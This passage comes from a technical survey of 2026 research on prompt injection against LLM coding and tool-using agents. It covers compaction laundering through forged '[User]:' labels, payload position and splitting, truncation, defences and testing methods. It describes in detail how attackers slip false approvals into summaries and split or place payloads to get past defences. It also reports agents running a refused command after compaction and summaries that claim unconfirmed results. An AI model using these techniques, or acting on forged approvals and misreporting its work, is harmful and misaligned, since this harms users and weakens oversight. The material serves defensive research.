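A model can also stop following a rule even when no summary has removed it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Early in a scripted debugging session, the model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

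Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as the conversation grows but keep following requirements, so a monitor that checks only for the required text would not detect the violations.

The other rules fit this conclusion less well. At turn 25, Mistral still never used the prohibited word "however" and avoided the first person in 97% of reports, but its compliance with a ban on code blocks had fallen to 53%. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule throughout. Only four models had separate results for each rule, and asking for a detailed report encourages bullet points. The models could also see their own earlier violations and may have copied them.

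Gamage didn't test security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, and the longest histories were around 35,000 tokens. The results do show that keeping a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns, which would also restore rules lost in compaction, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this.

### Tool output that returns as the user's words

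In the experiments on missing rules, the summary left out too much of what the user had said. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines summaries that attribute an attacker's words to the user.

Some harnesses join all the messages into one string before giving the history to the summariser. They mark who wrote each message with an in-band label, such as "[User]:", and leave copies of that label in tool output unchanged. As with forged chat markers, an attacker who puts the label in a web page can make a line look to the summariser like a message from the user.

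The summariser has to record the user's preferences and decisions, so even when it works as intended, it can include a false line from a page among them. The harness then puts the summary into the new prompt and discards the page, which was the only evidence of where the line came from.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in a tool output for nine coding harnesses. The approval was for the agent to run a certain setup command without asking. Three models each wrote five summaries per harness, and another model judged whether each summary attributed the approval to the user.

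| How the summariser receives the history | Harness | Summaries with the false approval |
|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode and Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate messages with typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue | 0 of 15 each |

In harnesses with typed roles, the role is a separate field that tool output can't change. Summaries in these harnesses often still mentioned the command, but as something the agent had read in a document. In harnesses that use a single string, the label accounts for most of the effect. In a separate test with pi's summary prompt, false approvals entered the summary as the user's words 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it.

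The length of the history made no difference to this step. With pi, the false approval remained in every summary, even when the history was about 908,000 tokens long. When Dabirsiaghi re-summarised the summaries four times, the planted text became neither weaker nor stronger.

This seems to conflict with the finding that summaries often drop the user's rules. The difference may come from how closely each sentence relates to the agent's tasks. In Chen's scenarios, the rule has little to do with the tasks that fill the history, and the summary is very short. Dabirsiaghi's approval names a command that the agent needs for its current task, and pi's summaries have a section for the user's constraints. An attacker can choose text that the summariser is likely to keep, while a user who states a rule probably isn't thinking about a future summary. No experiment has compared the two kinds of sentence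 under the same conditions.

### From a false approval to a command

A false approval in the summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a new agent with a shell tool and recorded whether it ran the attacker's command. In five runs at each length with one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the results were:

| Tokens in the original history | False approval in the summary | Agent ran the command |
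|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the clean arm, which used the same task without the false approval, the agent ran the command in none of the three runs at the longest length. When the approval really came from the user, the agent ran the command in five of five runs at 26,000 tokens and two of five at 263,000. The lower rate in long histories therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the forgery, since the rate also fell when the approval was real.

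The approval became less prominent in the summary as the history grew, because the summariser had more material to fit in. The agent obeyed in four of five runs, up from two, when the line was near the end of a long history, and in none when the line was repeated four times. Repeating a payload to get it past truncation may therefore make it less effective if the history is then summarised.

Shortening individual tool outputs may also make the attack more likely to succeed. OpenHands cut each event in the history to 500 characters before summarising it, which reduced a session of about 300,000 tokens to about 63,000. The agent then ran the command in four of five runs. With opencode, Cline and Aider, which passed more text to the summariser, it did so in one of five. The harnesses differ in other ways and each had only five runs, so a larger test is needed to show whether truncation caused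 the difference.

Most of the experiments used only parts of the harnesses. Dabirsiaghi combined their real summary prompts and code with invented conversations and a simple agent that ran commands without asking for approval. A harness with its own restrictions could block the command even if the model chose to run it. Codex's sandbox, for example, blocks network access by default, so it would have stopped the download.

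One experiment used the complete pi program with a scripted user. The agent first read the attacker's setup guide, inspected the script that the command would download and refused to run it. The harness then summarised the history. In one recorded session, the summary included the agent's concerns about the script but added that the user had approved it. The agent ran the command two seconds after the user asked what came next.

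The agent refused the command and then ran it after compaction in three of the six sessions with the false line and in none of the five without it. In one session without the line, the agent ran the command before compaction, so it could make this mistake without the attack. The sessions were short. Dabirsiaghi triggered compaction by hand and changed a setting so that pi had something to summarise.

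In the failed attacks, the agent's refusal often survived in the summary. Dabirsiaghi tested this by writing a thorough inspection and refusal into a longer history. The false approval still reached most of the summaries, but the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs. False claims that the agent had checked the script did not help the attacker much, because the summariser could compare them with the rest of the history. It could not check a claimed user approval this way.

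The command in these tests was harmless. Attempts to steal login details never succeeded in live testing, even when the summary contained the false approval. All the successful executions used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 attempts. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company, and has published the code and data.

### Checking a summary against the user's messages

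The simplest fix for the forged label is to change any imitation of it in tool output before joining the messages into one string. A harness can also keep the roles typed, as four of the nine already do. Telling the summariser to ignore injected commands was less reliable. In a test on a single-string history, Gemini CLI's version of this instruction reduced false attribution from 53% to 46% on an Anthropic model and from 83% to 62% on an OpenAI model.

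Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs after the model writes the summary. The harness still has the user's real messages, so a program can compare each statement attributed to the user with those messages and with the untrusted tool output. If a statement resembles the tool output more closely, the program labels it as having no known author. At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the false attributions and relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but relabelled 9%.

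Requiring an exact match with one of the user's messages wrongly relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate content, because summaries normally paraphrase. The tests of legitimate statements used only four clean sessions, and no attacker tried to evade the check. Someone who guessed how the user would phrase an approval could probably get more false statements through.

Typed roles leave some attribution problems unsolved, because the finished summary still enters the new prompt as a user message. Fei and colleagues studied how this affects Progent, a program that reads a user's request, derives a list of permitted tool calls and blocks all others. They had Progent derive a new list for each request, because this let the agent complete 68% of later tasks, compared with 12% when a single list covered the whole session.

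In one test, the user had specified an account for rent payments. The agent then read a notice that stated a different account as a fact but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived its permissions from a leading model's summary, it allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it derived its permissions from the user's own words.

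The summarising models often marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely did so for injected data. Fei and colleagues show that this limit applies to any system that receives only text. Let p_L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L is the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the attacker imitates a genuine record perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept the false value as often as the real one, even with a better summary prompt.

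In one solution, the agent continues from the summary, while Progent receives only the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives and copies the messages unchanged when the history is summarised. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits no actions. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker action succeeded.

This protects an account number that the user has stated. If the user instead asks the agent to pay whichever account appears on an invoice, the user's messages cannot show which invoice is genuine, so the system needs a trusted source for the invoice itself.

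### Results that the agent never confirmed

A summary can also introduce a false statement without an attacker. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session in which a script sent a series of requests to an online service. The results of the first two requests appeared in the terminal, but a timeout killed the script before it could save them.

The script's exit code, 143, showed that it had not finished normally, and the output file contained no successful results. The summary still listed both requests as complete and included results for them. The agent in a new session, the user, and Claude in a separate chat all accepted this as fact.

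The summary reported results that had appeared on the screen, but it lost the distinction between output the agent had seen and output the script had saved. A program that later tried to use the file would have found nothing there. The paper reports this as a single incident from one user's work, and it doesn't explain why the output file contained 11 failed requests when the script had supposedly stopped before writing its results.

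*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the action followed a specific statement in a summary. Earlier tool outputs supported only four of those statements, contradicted three, and provided no support for the other 22. The analysis covered only failed runs in ten scenarios, so it doesn't show how often summaries contain unsupported statements when the agent succeeds.

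Summaries can also remove the limits on a statement. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent has finished editing one file and should leave another unchanged. The summary leaves out that restriction and describes the user's request as removing a function everywhere, so the agent edits both files and the tests fail.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar loss in the memories that agents keep between sessions. When a system combined several memories, it often kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 pairings of model and memory system. The loss led to unauthorised actions, which were prevented by storing a label with each memory to show its authority.

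## Experiments on the position, length and splitting of injected text

Head-and-tail truncation keeps the beginning and end of a tool output. How much this helps an attacker depends partly on whether models follow a payload more readily there than in the middle. Five studies from 2026 varied the position of a payload, changed the amount of text around it or split it into pieces. None varied how a harness truncates output, so they provide only indirect evidence about truncation.

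### Position within a document

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave models long documents and asked them to review papers, screen résumés, decide whether to approve code changes, or summarise email threads. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task. Each tested model received the whole document in one call and had no tools. An attack succeeded if the model did what the attacker wanted, such as approving the code change or rating the paper 8 or 9 out of 9.

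To test position, Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and a payload that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a senior engineer. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

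The effect is largest in code review, where nearly all of the increase comes from moving the payload from the beginning of the code change to the middle. Moving it from there to the last line hardly helped. This suggests that the beginning is a poor place for a payload, rather than that the end is an especially good one.

The other tasks provide weaker evidence about the effect of position. The attack always succeeded in résumé screening, so that task can't show an effect. The differences in the email task could be due to chance, because with 100 documents per task the margin of error is up to ±9.6 percentage points.

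Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier legitimate instructions are less likely to override a payload that comes late in the prompt. But moving the payload also changed the text around it. In the résumés, for example, it appeared under education, under work experience or in a footnote. A model may treat an odd sentence in a footnote differently from one in a list of degrees, however far it is from the end.

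The position results come only from the small Llama model. The same kind of payload also worked on newer models, succeeding on average across the four tasks 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Without a payload, these models produced the attacker's preferred result 8% and 10% of the time, respectively.

### Position in a README

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the position of injected text in installation instructions made little difference. They built ReadSecBench, a collection of 500 real README files with added payloads, and tested a commercial computer-use agent that could run commands, open files and connect to the internet. The payloads resembled setup steps but told the agent to send a private file to the attacker.

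The attack succeeded in up to 85% of trials, and Kao and colleagues report that success stayed high at all three positions they tested. The agent also followed links in a README and carried out instructions in the linked files. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions.

The difference in task may explain why the two studies disagree. A code reviewer reads the whole change and then gives one verdict on all of it. An agent installing software works through the README and acts on each step in turn, so it reaches a false step whether that step is near the top or the bottom. Kao and colleagues add that any instruction in an installation guide looks relevant to an agent whose job is to install the software.

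The results may also differ because the studies used different models and different kinds of payload, a message from a senior engineer in one case and a setup step in the other. LongPIBench's documents run to tens of thousands of tokens, while many READMEs are much shorter. The results may conflict less than they seem, since success can remain high at every position and still vary somewhat. Settling the question would require putting the same payload in the same README and asking one model both to review the file and to follow its instructions.

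A build log partly resembles both cases, because an agent reads it both to judge whether the build worked and to find out what to do next. If the task explains the difference, position should matter less for a payload that poses as advice for fixing the build than for one that tries to change the agent's verdict.

### Depth in a sequence of tool calls

An agent can also encounter a payload early or late in a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) calls this injection depth. A payload at depth 1 is in the output of the first tool in the planned sequence, and one at depth 3 is in the output of the third. Rashidi always added the payload after the tool's normal output, so its position within the full output stayed the same.

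The experiment used 20 scenarios, each with a planned sequence of three tools. In one scenario, the agent had to find a financial report, read it and write a note about it. Rashidi ran GPT-4o-mini once per scenario at each depth and recorded whether the agent stopped before reaching the payload, reached it without following it, or followed it.

| Depth | Did not reach the payload | Reached it but did not follow it | Followed it | Success among runs that reached it |
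|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 2 and 10% at depth 3. It is the product of two shares:

success rate = share of runs that reach the payload × share of those that follow it

At depth 1, this is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, and at depth 2 it is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. The share that reached the payload fell by more than half between these depths, while the share that followed it changed only a little. In one scenario, a user asked about the week's meetings. The agent looked at the calendar, answered and stopped, so it never made the contact search whose result carried the payload at depth 2.

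The lower figure at depth 3 is based on only seven runs that reached the payload. Rashidi counted a payload as reached if the agent made enough tool calls, but agents did not always call the tools in the planned order. One of the two successes at depth 3 happened because the agent called the third tool first. The zeros at depths 4 and 5 are weak evidence about longer tasks, because no scenario needed more than three calls.

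Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow a payload at any depth. At depth 1, it answered without calling a tool in 9 of the 20 runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not follow the payload's instructions. A benchmark that reports only the attack success rate would not distinguish these two outcomes.

The wording of the payload may matter as much as its depth. At depth 1, GPT-4o-mini followed a plainly worded request in 25% of runs and a payload that assigned it a new role in 75%. The samples were again 20 runs each, and no wording showed a statistically significant difference from the original. In Rashidi's detailed results, allowing three or seven turns instead of five had almost no effect, but an overview chart in the same paper shows a much lower success rate for three turns.

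A payload's depth in the sequence of tool calls and its position within an output affect exposure differently. If a model receives a complete build log, a payload on line 500 arrives in the same call as line 1. A payload in the third tool's output arrives only if the agent calls that tool. Offloading the log can remove this difference, because the agent then has to make another call to reach line 500.

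Rashidi suggests sanitising only the first tool output, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. But that share reflects the short tasks, which the agent could often finish after one call. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls, and this defence would miss any payload in a file that the agent opened later.

### Length and defences

Truncation makes a surviving payload a larger share of what the model reads. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this makes the payload more effective. They kept the paper, payload and model the same and varied how much of the paper the model received. The table shows the attack success rate with no defence and with each of two defences: PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the payload, and MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions.

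| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The last row may not be comparable with the others, because its values are identical to averages over all four tasks elsewhere in the paper. The separate results for paper review are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign. Whichever figures are right, both defences worked much better on an abstract than on a full paper.

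Without a defence, the payload was slightly less successful in the abstract, where it made up the largest share of the text. A larger share therefore did not help the attacker, and with a defence it seems to have hurt. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the defences weakened because there was more ordinary text or because the payload's relative position changed.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested the effect of length in *MINE* using matched pairs of short and long passages. They took 900 questions from an existing dataset, each with a short passage containing the answer. A model then added 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic before the sentence with the answer and another 1,500 to 2,000 after it, without revealing the answer. After quality checks, 694 questions remained, each with a short passage and a long one averaging 4,032 words. The long versions form the LC-Inj-SQuAD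 benchmark.

The table gives average success rates for five fixed types of attack. "Reminder" precedes the passage with a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in it, and "warning" tells the model about malicious content. "Sandwich" repeats the user's question after the passage. RAGDefender filters out passages by comparing their meanings, and MINE keeps only the parts that best match the question.

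| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B, short → long | Llama-3.1-70B, short → long | Qwen3-30B, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Sandwich | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |
| RAGDefender | 83.1% → 87.0% | 52.3% → 81.0% | 68.7% → 66.1% |
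| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

As in LongPIBench, length made little difference when there was no defence. Three of the defences, the reminder, the warning and RAGDefender, became much weaker on long passages, but only on Llama-3.1-70B. Phan and colleagues argue that longer text dilutes the effect of the instructions added by the reminder and the warning. RAGDefender adds no instructions, and they argue that it can't find the payload among so many more pieces of text because it ignores the user's question. Neither explanation fits the other two models well, though on those models the same defences had prevented few attacks even in short passages.

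Sandwich became slightly more effective on all three models. This defence places the user's question after the passage, close to where the model begins its answer, however long the passage is. A reminder placed before the passage gets further from the answer as the passage grows. The result is consistent with later text having more influence, but Phan and colleagues do not state where in the passages the fixed payloads were, so the effects of length and position may be mixed here too.

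MINE shortens a passage by dividing it into short spans, converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selecting a set of spans that match the question and resemble each other. For the long passages, it kept 40 spans. On short passages, Phan and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that kept the five spans most similar to the question. With Llama-3.1-70B, 7.6% of attacks succeeded under the simpler rule and 0.6% under MINE. The choice of which text to keep can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed, at least when a rule selects by content.

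An attacker who knew how MINE worked did better, putting one payload at the beginning of the passage and another at the end, both written to match its topic. On Llama-3.1-70B, this attack succeeded against MINE 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% in long ones. Against Sandwich, the success rate rose from 16.3% in short passages to 39.8% in long ones, the opposite of the trend with fixed attacks.

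Head-and-tail truncation keeps those same two locations. But the attacker changed both the wording and the placement, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. MINE also kept 40 spans from a long passage and only five from a short one, which gave payloads in long passages more chances to be kept.

Length creates a different problem for scanners. Liu and colleagues divided each document into segments and flagged the document if a detector flagged any of them. With shorter segments, detectors missed fewer payloads but raised more false alarms, partly because each additional segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of clean documents with 20 segments each.

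### Instructions split into fragments

An attacker can split a payload into pieces. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would act on an instruction split into two incomplete fragments, with a general cue to combine them. They used seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments, and tested each model on 81 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The goals included leaking data, deleting it and damaging someone's reputation.

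Lee and colleagues surrounded the fragments with ordinary filler text and varied its length. The next table compares the split instructions with complete ones. The four-model column gives averages for the models they also tested without filler. Its figures for 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Filler, in tokens | Split instruction, four models | Split instruction, all seven models | Complete instruction, four models |
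|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | not tested | 29.3% |
| 2,000 | 69.8% | 54.1% | not tested |
| 4,000 | 73.5% | 56.4% | not tested |
| 8,000 | 75.3% | 61.4% | 25.3% |
| 16,000 | 70.4% | 60.8% | not tested |

The split instructions never worked without filler but usually worked with 2,000 tokens of it, and adding more made little difference. Filler did not make complete instructions more effective. Lee and colleagues chose the four models because splitting had helped most on them, so the contrast is probably larger than it would be for a typical model.

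The experiment does not show why this happens. Models may recognise an attack more easily when the fragments are adjacent. But adjacent fragments would amount to a complete instruction, and complete instructions succeeded 29.3% of the time.

These success rates apply to a persistent attacker. An automated search tested each attack against the target agent up to 129 times and revised it based on the results. Fragments not adapted to the target succeeded only 5.1% of the time on average. The same kind of search also revised the complete instructions in the table, which makes comparing them with the fragments fairer.

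The benefit of splitting varied by model and environment. On GPT-5.6 Luna, complete instructions without filler succeeded 1.2% of the time, while split instructions with 16,000 tokens of filler succeeded 14.8% of the time. On Ministral-3-14B, another automated attack that used complete instructions succeeded 84.0% of the time, more than the split version did at any length. The gain from splitting was much smaller in the GitHub environment than in email or Slack.

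Lee and colleagues ran a test that resembles what truncation might do to such an attack. They took attacks that had succeeded with 8,000 tokens of filler, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text and ran them again. None succeeded with only the cue left, but between 0% and 29.3% succeeded with the cue and one fragment, depending on the model, the environment and which fragment remained. A single fragment was sometimes enough for the agent to guess the rest. The search could not adapt the attack to the missing text, so an attacker who expected the loss might do better.

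The fragments can also arrive in separate tool outputs. The average success rate was then 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 96.3% for Ministral-3-14B. Lee and colleagues repeated each fragment several times and added some introductory text, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for a single output. Still, the results show that a scanner can't rely on checking each output separately, because no single output contains the complete instruction.

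### Applying the results to truncation

Combining the code-review results with the survival condition gives an estimate of how truncation might affect an attack. If truncation removes the payload, the expected approval rate is only the model's rate without an injection, which was 13% for the small Llama model. If the payload survives, the expected rate is the one measured for its position.

| Rule | Payload at front | Payload in middle | Payload at end |
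|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Head only | 53% | 13% | 13% |
| Tail only | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| Head-and-tail | 53% | 13% | 87% |

These figures are projections that assume the cut affects the result only by removing or keeping the payload. Head-and-tail truncation would then protect against a payload in the middle, but not against an attacker who can write the last line. Head-only truncation would reduce that attacker to the 13% baseline, but would also hide genuine errors at the end. An attacker who can also write the first line would still reach 53%. The README study suggests that the front may be a stronger position for a payload when the agent is following instructions than when it is reviewing a text.

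The projections also treat a payload's position in the original output as its position in the view. Suppose a harness cuts 100,000 characters to the first and last 5,000. A payload that began 95.5% of the way through the original now begins 55% of the way through the view. LongPIBench found almost the same result for payloads near the middle and near the end, so the difference may not matter much, but another model could respond differently.

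Truncation should make splitting harder for an attacker who cannot control where the fragments fall. With the same cut, two 200-character fragments at independent random positions both survive whole about 0.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a single 200-character payload. These odds don't apply if the attacker can choose the positions. When the fragments are in separate outputs, the harness truncates each output separately, so a fragment in a short output can arrive uncut.

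Many of the texts in these experiments are short enough that a current harness would not truncate them. The long passages in LC-Inj-SQuAD average 4,927 tokens, less than half of the 10,000-token limit for the Codex models described earlier. Most would also fit within the 30,000 characters that Claude Code allows for a successful command. Strands Agents, however, would offload most of them because its threshold is 2,500 tokens. The split instructions worked with 2,000 tokens of filler, so a split attack can be short enough to avoid truncation.

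The largest unknown is how truncation itself changes the agent's behaviour, which these experiments did not measure. Dropping the middle can remove evidence that would make the model doubt a payload. The truncation notice might make the model more cautious, or lead it to fetch the missing text, where it might encounter a second payload at a greater depth. The experiments also did not measure the effects of compaction, which could later remove one fragment of a split instruction or join two fragments into a single sentence.

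## How to test an agent for attacks through shortened context

The studies of position and length do not show how truncation itself changes an agent's behaviour, but developers can measure this on their own systems. One set of tests runs without a model and checks which parts of a tool output the harness puts in the prompt. A second set places harmless instructions in those parts and records whether a real model follows them.

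It helps to measure whether the payload reaches the model separately from whether the model follows it, because the attack success rate is zero both when a model never receives a payload and when it ignores one. Results also don't carry over from one harness to another, because the harness determines what a tool returns. In *Step-Zero Attack* (2026), the same model received different text under different harnesses.

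### Testing the harness without a model

The developer replaces the model with a small program that saves every request from the harness in full and returns scripted responses. The first response calls a tool. The harness runs the tool, shortens the output and sends its next request, which contains the exact text the model would have received.

The tool prints text containing markers, which are unique, meaningless strings that the developer can search for in the saved request. To mark every position, the developer can build the whole output from 12-character blocks that each contain their own offset. A 60,000-character output, the length of the example build log, has 5,000 such blocks. If the harness keeps 6,000 characters from each end, the request should contain 500 whole blocks from each end. If it contains only 497 and a half from each end, the harness is keeping 5,970 characters at each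 end, perhaps because it counts a 60-character elision notice towards the 12,000-character total.

Some harnesses choose what to keep by keyword or format, so a test with blocks of digits may not show how they shorten real output. The developer should repeat the test with a real log and one 12-character marker per run, placed just inside or outside each limit.

| Marker begins at offset | What the request should contain |
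|---|---|
| 5,988 | The whole marker, at the end of the head |
| 5,989 | Its first 11 characters |
| 6,000 | Nothing |
| 53,988 | Nothing |
| 53,989 | Its last character |
| 54,000 | The whole marker, at the start of the tail |

The output length should also be varied in the same way, with runs just below, exactly at and just above each threshold. A run between two thresholds would reveal a gap like the one in Cursor, where the harness neither showed nor saved part of the output. Other runs should include a command that fails, an output on a single long line, and text in a language other than English, since each changes what at least one current harness keeps.

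If the harness stores the full output, the scripted program can request it page by page and check that every marker comes back. Compaction needs a real model to write the summary, but the developer can still save the text the summariser receives and the new prompt the harness builds afterwards. They should also save the security scanner's input, because a marker that is in the prompt but not in that input shows where a payload could pass unchecked.

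*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes similar measurements on an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces. The agent's harness destroyed a third of all tool results before they reached the model. One list in the tool data arrived in 99.3% of calls, so checking only that list would have missed the problem. According to the paper's survey, two of seven agent frameworks cut tool output in the same unsafe way.

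The test's logs can also be too short to show whether truncation occurred. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared a limit of 100,000 bytes per tool output with one of 30,000 on 12 coding tasks. The logs kept at most the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody could tell whether any output had reached the 30,000-byte limit. An earlier version of the paper still treated the result as evidence that truncation did not explain a difference between harnesses. The later version calls the experiment inconclusive and recommends recording every truncation and the original length of every output.

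### A harmless payload

In tests with a real model, the payload should request something harmless that the agent would almost never do otherwise and that software can detect. For example, it can ask the agent to call a dummy note-saving tool with a code that changes every run. If the agent calls the tool with the current code, it followed this payload and not one left over from an earlier run.

Testers can also replace dangerous tools with simulated ones. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, gave an agent eight simulated tools for actions such as sending email, running commands and transferring money. Each tool recorded its arguments and returned an invented result, so the experimenters could see what the agent attempted without the actions being carried out.

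Obeying a harmless request doesn't show that a model would obey a harmful one. Ying and colleagues counted a full success in 35.7% of runs when the payload only asked for certain text in the reply, but in just 2.5% when it asked for a sensitive action. Only 3 of the 35 objectives asked only for text, yet they account for more than half of the full successes, so a combined rate would mostly reflect what the agent wrote, not what it did. A developer can use harmless payloads to learn whether position and truncation matter, then use a simulated dangerous tool to retest the conditions in which attacks succeeded most often.

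The test should send the payload through the real tool instead of putting it straight into the prompt. Ying and colleagues tested each kind of content both as plain text and as a file that software had to read. Payloads in hidden Unicode characters never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs as files. Pasting the payload into the prompt would also skip the harness's truncation.

### Conditions to compare

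The effect of a payload's position depends on whether the harness truncates the output, so testing position and truncation separately could be misleading. A factorial design avoids this by testing them in combination. The table shows one example.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Position of the payload | Start; just inside the head limit; middle; just inside the tail limit; end |
| Length of the output | Below the limit; slightly above it; five times the limit |
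| View | Full output; truncated output; truncated output followed by a read of the stored middle |

An output below the limit has only one view, which gives 5 combinations. The two longer outputs have three views each, which gives another 30. With 20 runs for each of the 35 combinations, the attack tests need 700 runs.

The developer produces the full view by raising the harness's limit, which Codex users can do with a setting. They produce the third view by starting the model from a prepared history in which the agent has already requested the middle of the stored file. A separate set of runs should let the agent decide whether to request it. These runs estimate r, the chance that the agent later reads a part that the harness left out, which the earlier example assumed to be 50%.

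Every view also needs a clean arm, in which ordinary text of the same length replaces the payload, so that the cut falls in the same place. This arm has no payload position to vary, so it adds 7 combinations and brings the total to 840 runs. It shows how often the agent performs the supposedly unusual action without an attack, and how often it completes the user's task. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured attacks by the requests an agent sent to an attacker's server, and found no such requests in 120 runs with harmless pages. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran each task with and without attacks to isolate the effect of the injection.

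Each run should start in a fresh environment, since a file or memory from one run could influence the next. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) ran every injection 50 times, each time in a new container (an isolated copy of the software environment).

Truncation removes the middle of a tool's output, shortens the text and adds an elision notice, all at once. One more test condition can isolate the effect of the notice. In it, the tool returns only the text that would have survived truncation, without a notice and short enough that the harness doesn't truncate it. If the agent behaves as it did with the truncated output, the notice probably made little difference.

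These tests all use a payload, but truncation can also mislead an agent by hiding a fact, such as the skipped tests on line 500. To test for this, the developer prepares a second log in which line 500 shows that all the tests passed. The developer then gives the agent each log with the earlier request to publish the package if the tests passed, and a dummy tool records any attempt to publish. The developer should count how often the agent opens the stored log before deciding and how often it tries to publish the untested package.

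### Not shown, ignored or followed

If an attack fails, the developer needs to know whether truncation removed the payload or the model received it and ignored it. If truncation removed it, raising the output limit may expose the model to the payload for the first time. If the model ignored it, the limit may not have affected the result.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked how far an injection travels through an agent system. Every payload contained a canary, a random token that a logger could search for. In the main relay test, agent A read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory, and agent B read the memory and sent a report. Wang defined four stages:

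- Exposed: the canary is in a tool result.
- Persisted: agent A writes it to the shared memory.
- Relayed: agent B reads it from the memory.
- Executed: it appears in the arguments of an outgoing tool call.

The table shows how many runs reached each stage.

| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
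| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When agent B ran on Claude, it never received the canary, because agent A had left it out of the summary. The last column alone is therefore not evidence that agent B resisted the attack. Across the undefended text attacks among the study's 950 runs, the overall success rate was 53% for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for DeepSeek Chat, 3% for GPT-5-mini and 0% for both Claude models.

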